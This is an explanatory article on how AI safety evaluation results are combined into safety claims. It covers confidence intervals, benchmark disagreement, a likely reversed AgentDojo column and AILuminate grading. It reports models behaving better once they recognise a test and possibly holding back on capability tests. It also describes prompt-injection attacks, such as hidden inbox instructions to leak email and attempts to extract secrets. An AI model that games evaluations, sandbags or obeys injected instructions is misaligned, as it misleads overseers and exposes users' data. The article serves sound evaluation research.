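# How safety test results are combined and reported in claims that AI systems are safe

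## How a test result becomes a claim that a system is safe

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them for harmful behaviour before release, and often afterwards. These tests, called safety evaluations, check whether a system does something harmful or could help someone do it. Some put thousands of questions about drugs, weapons or self-harm to a chatbot. Others give a system a computer and a task, and check whether it oversteps its instructions. No single test covers everything that could go wrong with a system that millions of people use, so a claim that the system is safe has to draw on many results. Someone selects those results, decides how to handle conflicts between them, and writes the conclusion.

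In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says it uses evaluations, or "evals", to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. The company acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

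### From one conversation to a verdict

In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its appropriate response rate was 94%, compared with 64% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The figures come from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of that card, lists them among results for ten categories of risk.

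The 94% comes from a set of test items. For a conversation, an item is a scenario that specifies who the user is, what the user wants and how the conversation escalates. The developer's staff write the scenarios or take them from somebody else's collection, and so decide how severe the cases are, which languages they cover and what an appropriate reply would look like. Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains a method Anthropic describes for running such conversations, in which an AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model has just written, so the conversation goes differently on every run.

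The tester sets the conditions under which the model answers, including whether the usual safeguards are on, what standing instructions the model gets, and whether it can still see earlier questions. These conditions can produce a finding by themselves. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta sent four models 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts to see whether they would answer when they should ask for clarification or decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to fall into a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts that no other model showed. In a revised analysis, Gupta gave each prompt its own session and found that the refusals, though real, came from sending the prompts one after another in a single thread.

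Each answer now needs a score. Gupta used a fixed rule that sorted answers into nine categories. Free-flowing conversations are hard to score by rule, so developers often use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers. The developer picks the judge and writes its marking instructions. According to Anthropic, judge models may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own developer. A judge may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning.

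The scoring rule also determines whether the final percentage counts replies or conversations. Anthropic's approach fails a model on a whole conversation if any one of its replies is inappropriate. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are inappropriate, independently of one another, and each conversation has five replies. The model would pass 98% of the time when scored by reply, but about 90% when scored by conversation. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell which rule the developer applied.

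Evaluators average the scores, first into a rate over all items and then into a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. The result depends heavily on which items are in the set. On one set of harder prompts, Mythos Preview gave harmless answers 99.14% of the time, about level with other models. According to the online summary, the models scored about the same because the set left out one category, illegal substances. The choice of categories therefore affected whether the new model looked better than the others.

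The next step up is the aggregate score, which combines several test results into one number or grade. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 language models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. They aimed to run every major model on the same tests, which addresses the problem that developers otherwise report whichever tests they like. But the Stanford group still chose the five benchmarks, and that choice matters because benchmarks labeled "safety" can rank the same models differently.

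The description of a test score can claim more than the test measured. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on evaluation, gives an example from outside safety. Anthropic, like other developers, reported a score of 87% on GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its writers wanted material for studying how humans can supervise AI systems. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) makes the same point by noting that many people who cannot name the capital of Laos will pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Batalis, a biochemist who writes on AI and biology, adds a case closer to safety. A model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol has not shown that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed.

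In the last step, the developer goes from the sentences to a verdict by judgement rather than calculation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of a later Anthropic system card, calls the company's decisions on its risk categories "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are right. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, makes the sharper complaint that developers usually do not explain why results that often look strong should indicate safety.

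Outsiders have begun to see this step. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team can see far more than a system card contains, but its access depends on Anthropic's invitation. Evaluators have no uniform set of rules, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between them and the companies, along with possible conflicts of interest.

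### Why a refusal rate misleads

The simplest safety score is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a system declines. Much of Anthropic's November guidance goes against relying on it. A model that refuses every question touching on suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but would fail a person who needed support or a referral to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a passage in which Anthropic counts turning away someone in crisis as a failure in its own right. In biology and cybersecurity, where the same question can come from a student or an attacker, Anthropic wants a model to help with the legitimate request and withhold the operational details.

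A test has poor construct validity when it measures something other than what its user cares about. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an extreme case at Anthropic, where some of the company's models scored 0 on a benchmark of social bias on which 0 means no bias. The team took this for progress until a colleague who had helped build the benchmark asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they were not. The same document reports that trivial changes of format, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could change accuracy on a widely used knowledge test by about 5%.

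Anthropic addresses the refusal problem by measuring both compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal, which means declining harmless ones. Either rate alone would be easy to improve by making the other worse. In the child-safety tests, Mythos Preview declined 0.04% of harmless requests, compared with 0.67% for Opus 4.6, and did about as well as earlier models on harmful ones.

A second remedy is to test whole conversations. People get harmful material out of a model by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In Anthropic's example, a user seeks help with a romance scam through a series of questions that each look innocent, presenting it as help for a recently widowed relative who wants to meet a financially secure partner.

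Anthropic also advises developers to check AI graders against human experts, document their settings so that others can repeat the test, and use fresh items, because a model may have seen old ones in training. This advice comes from the company's own experience as a developer. Anthropic does not claim to have found that evaluations built this way predict real harm better, and some of the advice conflicts with other needs. After incidents in its own testing, the company paused many evaluations that give models internet access. The pause makes testing safer but yields less evidence on how models behave online.

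### What no failures can show

Anthropic also tells developers to report uncertainty, and the reason is easiest to see when a test finds no failures. If testers try n times to make a model misbehave and never succeed, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 0%. The true rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. A confidence interval puts an upper limit on the true rate. It is a range computed from the data by a method that, over many repetitions of the test, would produce ranges containing the true rate a stated share of the time, usually 95%.

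The calculation for zero failures is short. If the true failure rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 50 tries is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

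At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures daily. This is the upper limit from a test with no failures, and the real figure could be far lower. The limit also assumes that everyday use resembles the test. If only one use in a hundred is of the risky kind that the test items represent, the limit falls to 300 a day. If real attackers are more persistent than the testers were, the limit does not hold, because the formula covers only the kind of attempts the testers made.

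Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for grant applicants, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple one-question tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. By the rule of three, a flawless run at those sizes would still be consistent with failure rates of up to 0.3% and 3%. The items need to be distinct because putting 50 prompts to a model 20 times each yields 1,000 answers that give a good picture of those 50 prompts but little more evidence about any others. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, testers would need about three million independent tries without a failure. For rare and grave harms, passing a test of ordinary size is therefore not enough to support a safety claim, and a developer needs some other kind of argument as well.

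The same reasoning applies when there are failures. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had each faced 100 conversations, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 97% for Mythos Preview and from about 54% to 73% for Opus 4.6. We could then be confident that Mythos Preview does better than Opus 4.6, but much less sure of its exact score.

### Four claims under one word

"Safe" can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support another at all. Anthropic's guidance, for example, uses "safety evaluation" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not for tests of specific capabilities. A model could do well on every test of propensity and still have a dangerous capability.

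The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is about the most the model could do for a capable and determined user, so the evidence has to come from a serious attempt to draw that ability out. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it requires good prompts, suitable tools, enough time, and safeguards turned off. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. If a model completes a task, testers know that it can, but if it fails, a better prompt might have led it to succeed.

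A developer can narrow the gap by using tasks much easier than the dangerous one and showing that the model fails those too, despite strong elicitation. The developer then has to defend the assumption that the easier task really is a necessary step, and *Declare and Justify* (2024) asks developers to state and justify such assumptions openly. A newer difficulty is that a model might hold back on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a human has instructed it to or because it chooses to. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats this as a possibility. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability matters most where a developer has set a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it has said it will add safeguards.

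**The model has the ability but will not misuse it.** This claim depends on how the model behaves across situations nobody can list in advance, including ones where it believes the stakes are real. The main obstacle to testing this is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, states that the model recognised many test settings as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation".

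Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *How we measure alignment* reports OpenAI's finding that models which often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped somewhat in ranking models even though they underestimated how often some models respected warnings.

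OpenAI responds by combining fixed tests with monitoring of real work and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour, since each misses things the others may catch. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports the case for monitoring. Before letting staff use the model in autonomous tools, the company ran a 24-hour round of about 12 assessments and found no coherent misaligned goals. According to *Section 4a* of the same online summary, the most concerning behaviours came to light only later, during monitored internal use.

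**Safeguards stop misuse.** Under this claim, the model could do harm, but refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans prevent its misuse. Supporting the claim requires tests by skilled, motivated people who can try many times and change tactics to get past these safeguards. It also requires a count of what gets through, which is difficult to get.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually specific figures for one safeguard, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. This self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The first two percentages measure agreement with another automated detector, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both systems missed. A 1% error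 rate would also produce 100,000 false alarms to sort through for every ten million harmless conversations. Flagging a conversation stops misuse only if someone or something acts on the flag in time. The paper presents self-assessment as one layer among several, and since June the method has found large-scale misuse that the others had not. This is good evidence that the layer is worth adding and that the earlier layers had gaps.

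**The model is safer than its predecessor.** This claim needs less support than the others, because flaws in a test may affect both models alike. It requires the same items, settings and judge for both models, an uncertainty interval for the difference, and a look at the answers themselves. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports that Marius Buleandra of Anthropic saw a newer model beat an older one by nine points on a data-analysis test. He read the transcripts before reporting the result, and the gain began to look doubtful because the newer model had a habit of adding clauses to its database queries that limited the number of rows returned.

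Even a sound comparison between models doesn't establish that the better one is safe. A rise from 64% to 94% is large, but the model still fails in 6% of cases. An improvement in one kind of safety also doesn't imply an improvement in another. A new model may respond better to people in distress but also be more useful to an attacker because it is more capable.

### Reviews of many studies

The evidence for any of these claims usually comes from several studies, by different people, with different results. How far a reader can trust a review of this evidence depends on how the studies were chosen. In a narrative review, the author picks the studies. Even if the author knows the field and picks fairly, readers cannot tell, because they do not see which studies were left out. In a systematic review, the authors decide beforehand which databases, search terms and dates to use, and what counts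 as a relevant study. They then report every study that meets those rules, whatever its results, and another team can run the same search and compare.

A system card is more like a narrative review than a systematic one. The developer knows every test it ran and chooses which ones to describe. A systematic review of published system cards would remove the reviewer's discretion over which results to include, but it could not find results that developers chose not to release.

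## Four benchmarks that rank the same twelve models differently

Developers now offer many AI models as agents that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks. Agents can do harm through their actions as well as their answers, and researchers have built many tests for this. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 such benchmarks from the three years to March 2026. They scored twelve models on four of these benchmarks and found no sign that the four rankings agreed on which models were safer.

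Benchmark choice affects safety rankings, and the study is a useful example of how. But its main result is less reliable than it looks, because one of the four columns in its results table is probably reversed.

### The four tests

AgentHarm tests misuse, in which the user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as commit fraud. Li and colleagues used 50 of its public tasks. The judge model was GPT-5.4, one of the twelve models under test.

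AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. A user might ask for a summary of some meeting notes while a message in the inbox contains an instruction to leak the user's last email. Li and colleagues ran 50 attacks in each of these four settings and in an extended version of the office suite, then averaged the results. InjecAgent is a simpler test that gives the model one tainted tool result and checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool. Li and colleagues used 50 cases with strengthened attack prompts because most models scored near zero on the ordinary version.

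ODCV-Bench tests agents without an attacker, by giving them a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking an ethical or legal constraint. Each of its 40 scenarios comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the result and one that only rewards it for doing so. Four AI judges rate how severe any violation is. If the tested model is from the same family as one of the judges, its score comes from the other three. Li and Fung also helped to build this benchmark, and they used its published scores instead of running it again.

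The table gives the unsafe rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, as Li and colleagues report them. A higher rate is meant to be worse.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 (1–13) | 100 (98–100) | 0 (0–7) | 24 (16–34) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 (1–13) | 50 (43–56) | 0 (0–7) | 36 (26–47) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 (2–16) | 100 (98–100) | 0 (0–7) | 12 (6–20) |
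| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 (2–16) | 100 (98–100) | 0 (0–7) | 45 (35–56) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 (2–16) | 55 (49–61) | 0 (0–7) | 33 (23–43) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 (4–21) | 50 (44–57) | 0 (0–7) | 39 (29–50) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 (6–24) | 89 (85–92) | 0 (0–7) | 35 (25–46) |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 (6–24) | 97 (94–99) | 0 (0–7) | 25 (17–35) |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 (8–29) | 76 (70–81) | 0 (0–7) | 36 (27–47) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 (11–33) | 97 (94–98) | 0 (0–7) | 30 (21–41) |
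| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 (88–94) | 42 (29–56) | 16 (10–26) |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 (60–84) | 40 (34–46) | 2 (0–10) | 67 (56–76) |

Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because the service through which Li and colleagues reached the models kept limiting their requests.

Many of the gaps between models are too small to support a ranking. On AgentHarm, 4% is two tasks out of 50 and 6% is three. The first ten models all have intervals that overlap with their neighbours', and only Grok 4.20 clearly differs from the others.

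### Kendall's W

Li and colleagues summarised the agreement between the benchmarks with Kendall's W (the coefficient of concordance), which runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the order of the models. The calculation starts by ranking the eleven models that have all four scores from safest to least safe on each benchmark. Tied models share the average of the places they occupy. GPT-5.4 ties for first on AgentHarm (1.5), ties for last on AgentDojo (10), shares places one to ten on InjecAgent (5.5) and comes second on ODCV-Bench (2), for a total of 19. Grok 4.20 ranks first on AgentDojo and last on the other three, for a total of 34. The average total is 24.

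If the benchmarks agreed, some models would have very low totals and others very high ones. If they pulled in different directions, the totals would bunch around 24. W measures the spread. With S as the sum of the squared distances from the average total, m as the number of benchmarks and n as the number of models:

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

W is 1 when the four rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same rank total. Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94. The p-value is the chance of getting a W at least that large if the four rankings were unrelated. It is found by comparing m(n − 1)W, which is 4.0 here, with a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom.

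Four unrelated rankings don't produce a W of 0 on average. They produce 1/m, or 0.25, because some agreement always arises by luck. So 0.10 is below what chance would typically give. The same point shows up when W is converted into the average correlation between pairs of rankings:

(m × W − 1) / (m − 1) = (4 × 0.10 − 1) / 3 = −0.2

A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are exactly opposite. Four rankings cannot all be opposite to one another, so their average correlation cannot fall below −1/3. An average of −0.2 means that a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do slightly worse than average on the others. This result gives no evidence that the benchmarks agree, but with only eleven models it could easily be luck, so it doesn't rule out agreement.

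The published percentages give a slightly different W, about 0.15 (from S = 267), or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. The difference may come from how ties were handled, since ten models share one score on InjecAgent. The conclusion is the same, because 0.19 is still below 0.25.

### How weights pick the winner

Suppose a buyer takes the table as printed and wants to know which model is safest. By AgentDojo alone, it is Grok 4.20, at 40%. By the average of AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, it is Claude Opus 4.6, at 9%, and Grok comes last at about 70%. By the plain average of all four benchmarks, it is Qwen 3.5 Plus, at 22.5%. A cautious buyer might prefer the model whose worst score is lowest, in which case Qwen 3.5 Plus ties with GPT-OSS-120B at 50%.

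None of these rules is obviously wrong. The average suits someone who expects all four situations to arise about equally often, and the worst score suits someone who thinks an attacker will find the weakest point. A buyer whose agent never reads outside material could reasonably ignore both injection tests.

The top model also changes as AgentDojo's share of the total weight varies, with the other three benchmarks splitting the rest equally. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when AgentDojo's share is below about 13%, Qwen 3.5 Plus from there to about 77%, and Grok 4.20 above that. Equal weights give AgentDojo 25%, which puts Qwen 3.5 Plus first. Any single grade covering many hazards, such as the AILuminate benchmark's, requires a choice of weights like these.

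The study's own average also counts office work about twice, because it weights five settings equally and two of them are office suites with shared tasks. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation of a public version of the test, the extended office suite includes all the user tasks of the ordinary one. Only five of the models completed the extended suite, so the average doesn't cover the same settings for every model.

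### What the disagreement could mean

Li and colleagues write that the four benchmarks seem to measure independent dimensions of safety, but also that benchmark choice produces "contradictory safety conclusions". If the dimensions are independent, the conclusions don't contradict each other. A model can refuse a fraudster's request and still cut corners when its manager sets a target, so a test of one behavior need not predict the other. Disagreement would be a fault only if the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing, or if somebody used one of them to support a claim about safety in general.

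Of the four benchmarks, only AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the same risk, and InjecAgent barely separates the models. Ten of the twelve score zero on it, Grok 4.20 failed one case, and Llama 4 Maverick accounts for the other 21 failures. Zero failures in 50 is compatible with a true rate of several per cent, so the ten could still differ in ways the test didn't detect. Because of these ties, InjecAgent adds almost no ranking information to W, which in effect compares the other three rankings. Most of the conflict among those comes from AgentDojo. Its strongest correlation is with ODCV-Bench, at −0.53 on Kendall's tau, another rank measure. That correlation was no longer significant after Li and colleagues corrected for having tested six pairs.

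So a great deal depends on the AgentDojo column.

### Three scores of exactly 100%

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each have an AgentDojo rate of 100%. Taken literally, this means every attack in the sample worked on each model. Li and colleagues accept this reading and argue that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They also note that the model rankings agree closely across the four settings that most models completed, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92.

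This is hard to believe, because an attack in this test succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's whole task. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacker tasks that take one to twenty steps, and some involve obviously sensitive actions such as sending out a security code. When they published the benchmark, their attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Even a model that tried to follow every injected instruction would probably fail at a few. All three models also resisted every attack in InjecAgent.

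Attack success rates for the same models are far lower in other tests. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested models against AI attackers that converse over several turns, and the attackers succeeded in 7.9% of 315 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.5% on GPT-5.4. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 did much worse on those tasks, at 58% to 59%, but still well below 100%.

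Figures from developers are patchier. Anthropic publishes prompt-injection rates for its Claude models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports those for Opus 4.5, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. For Opus 4.6, a blog post by Superalign repeats numbers that it attributes to Anthropic, which deserve some caution because they are second-hand. Attacks on a coding agent had a 0% success rate even after 200 attempts. For an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface without safeguards, the rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% after 200. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent metrics.

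Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Persistence alone can lift the rate for one model from under 5% to over 60%. Tailoring the attack to the model can also raise it. In early 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, but that the success rate "increased dramatically" when government testers wrote new attacks specifically for it. Something similar might explain the three scores of 100%.

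Li and colleagues appear to have used the Inspect Evals version of AgentDojo, judging by their script names and the extended office suite, which US government testers added. Its default attack is a stock message claiming to override earlier instructions. The Inspect Evals maintainers note that stronger attacks exist but are not public. With the stock attack, they measured a success rate of 8.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% on GPT-4o in June 2025. A Claude model released much later would probably not fail every time under this set-up, since that would be a very large regression.

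A simpler explanation is that the benchmark's "security" score may measure the opposite of what its name suggests. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus this score. In the original AgentDojo, however, the security function "checks whether the attacker goal has been met", so a high score means that the attacks worked, and one minus the score is the share of attacks that failed. On that reading, a reported attack success rate of 100% means that every attack failed. The Inspect Evals documentation doesn't settle the matter, because it defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and then, in the same line, describes this as the "targeted attack success rate", which is the opposite quantity.

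Reversing all the settings together would leave the correlations among them unchanged, so the agreement between settings that Li and colleagues cite in defence of their reading doesn't show which direction is right. One entry does fit the printed direction better. Llama 4 Maverick is by far the easiest model to hijack on InjecAgent, but reversing the column would give it an attack rate of only 8% on AgentDojo. This could happen if a weak model calls an attacker's tool once but fails at a longer task. On balance, the column is more likely reversed than right. Someone should be able to check this with the scripts and result summaries that Li and colleagues released.

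### The same table with one column reversed

Reversing the column changes the study's main result. The AgentDojo attack rate becomes 0% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3% for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, and 60% for Grok 4.20. W rises from 0.15 to about 0.45, or from 0.19 to 0.56 with the correction for ties. The p-value falls to about 0.06 without the correction and 0.01 with it. The average correlation between pairs of rankings would rise from −0.2 to between 0.26 and 0.41. That is moderate agreement, although about half of the spread in the rank totals comes from Grok 4.20, which would now be last on all four benchmarks.

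The winner would depend much less on the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 would have both the lowest average (4.5%) and the lowest worst score (12%). GPT-5.4 would overtake it only if a buyer gave AgentHarm more than six times the weight of ODCV-Bench. Qwen 3.5 Plus would keep its average of 22.5%, because a score of 50% stays the same when the scale is reversed, but it would drop from first place to ninth of eleven.

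The claim that the rankings are no better than random depends heavily on a column that is probably reversed. Correcting it would still leave some disagreement, so the choice of benchmark matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro would look excellent on three benchmarks but have the second-highest rate of constraint violations on ODCV-Bench, 45%. Llama 4 Maverick has one of the lowest rates on ODCV-Bench and the highest on InjecAgent.

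### Opposite weaknesses within one benchmark

*Adaptive Adversaries* gives better evidence that models differ in which attacks they resist, as well as in how many. Across its 21 scenarios, the overall rates of successful attack on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 do not differ significantly. But when the models had to protect a secret from the session, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 initial attempts, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only one each. When the attacker made up a claim to authority, Gemini lost 8 of 15 and the others none. Fifteen attempts are too few to be reliable, so the testers ran more. With 60 attempts per model, Opus lost 30 in the secret scenario, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini lost 3. In the false authority scenario, Gemini lost 26, GPT-5.4 lost 1 and Opus lost none. Another round of 60 attempts per model in July gave the same pattern.

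This evidence is stronger than the twelve-model comparison because the testers reran the tests that showed surprising gaps, and because only the scenario changed while the attackers, scoring and models stayed the same. A buyer who saw only the overall rates would treat Opus and GPT-5.4 as interchangeable, which would be a mistake when choosing an agent that handles passwords.

The attacker's aim can also change how models rank. Most injection tests try to make the agent abandon its task and do something unrelated. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests attacks meant to induce answers that look right but contain an error or a harmful addition, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. These attacks worked more often than baseline attacks with a fixed target on all seven models tested. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically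 to resist prompt injection, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time with fixed targets in language tasks, compared with 36.7% for incorrect answers and 18.4% for harmful ones. The models also ranked differently under the two kinds of target, even though the user's tasks were the same.

### When safety scores follow general ability

Agreement between benchmarks would not settle the question either, because several tests can agree while measuring something other than safety. Richard Ren and colleagues made this argument in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. They scored a range of language models on standard capability tests and combined each model's results into one number, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then computed the rank correlation between this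 number and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

Scores on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge correlated closely with capability, while more capable models did worse on tests of hazardous knowledge. When a benchmark correlates closely with capability, a better score is little evidence of anything beyond a more capable model, and a developer could have achieved it without doing any safety work. The benchmark can still be useful, since a model that gets more facts right may well be safer for it.

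Later results for agents are more mixed, because greater ability can make a model either safer or less safe. Li and colleagues cite benchmarks on which larger or more capable models were more vulnerable to manipulation or more prone to misbehave on their own. They also cite the paper on WASP, a web-agent benchmark, which uses the term "security by incompetence" for agents that get hijacked but are too clumsy to finish the attacker's job. DecodingTrust-Agent Platform reports, for example, that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had an attack rate of 30.9%, well below the rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because its limited context caused it to miss the injected text. That low rate is not evidence of resistance, and a version with a longer context might well score worse.

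Capability alone does not determine how well a model resists attack, however. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded against Kimi K2 only 4.8% of the time. Anthropic's later models have improved further on a different test, run by Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate after 15 attempts of 2.0% against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

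A test can separate these explanations only if it also measures whether the agent does its legitimate job. AgentDojo does this by reporting the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Of the 40 benchmarks in the catalogue by Li and colleagues, 24 measure only safety, and an agent that does nothing could rank first on those. Their proposed reporting rules therefore include a joint measure of safety and usefulness.

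### One name for several measurements

The confusion over AgentDojo's security score is an extreme case of a common problem. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each one defines its metrics. Metrics with the same name often measure different things. A "safety score" can be the share of cases in which a model leaks no forbidden information, an equally weighted average of safety for particular kinds of user, or a weighted score for medical answers. Some versions of the attack success rate count every successful attempt, while others count each successful strategy once or grade the severity of the result.

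Methods for computing composite scores vary just as much. Some benchmarks in the catalogue weight every part equally, some weight by subject area, and some give certain rules absolute priority over others. Li and colleagues did not combine the four percentages in their table because they considered the metrics too different for a single leaderboard.

Solanke also found the reverse problem, where one test produces several scores that look like separate evidence. The NESSiE benchmark, for example, reports a safety score, a helpfulness score and a joint score from the same pairs of cases. The joint score is useful because a model gets credit only if it both withholds what it should and provides what it should, but the three scores are not independent results.

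The catalogue gives examples of these clashes, but Solanke did not count how many of the 195 benchmarks use the same metric name for different measurements, and says a systematic count would strengthen the case. The catalogue does give figures on upkeep. The code repositories of 137 benchmarks are stale, as are 96 of the datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face, so a user who finds an ambiguous definition may have nobody to ask for a fix.

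## AILuminate: one safety grade from many kinds of hazard

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of technology companies, universities and other organisations, runs the AILuminate safety benchmark and intends to maintain it for years. AILuminate tests chatbots on twelve kinds of hazard and gives each system one overall grade, from Poor to Excellent, along with a grade for each hazard. The current version, v1.1, has the same twelve hazard categories as v1.0 (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. It describes v1.0, but the MLCommons website still uses the same grading scale.

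### How MLCommons works out a grade

Five of the hazards are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas or anthrax. Another five are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. MLCommons calls the last two, sexual content and specialised advice, "contextual", because an answer that suits one product may be unacceptable in another.

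A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. For crimes, weapons and self-harm, a response violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses the harm. A response that only describes the harm is acceptable. For specialised advice, which covers health, law, money and elections, the response needs a disclaimer, but nobody checks whether the advice is correct.

The test gives the system 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher, but none imitate an expert attacker.

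A second set of 12,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same pool, is for practice. MLCommons originally published a tenth of this practice set and now describes all of it as public. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers cannot train their models on its prompts.

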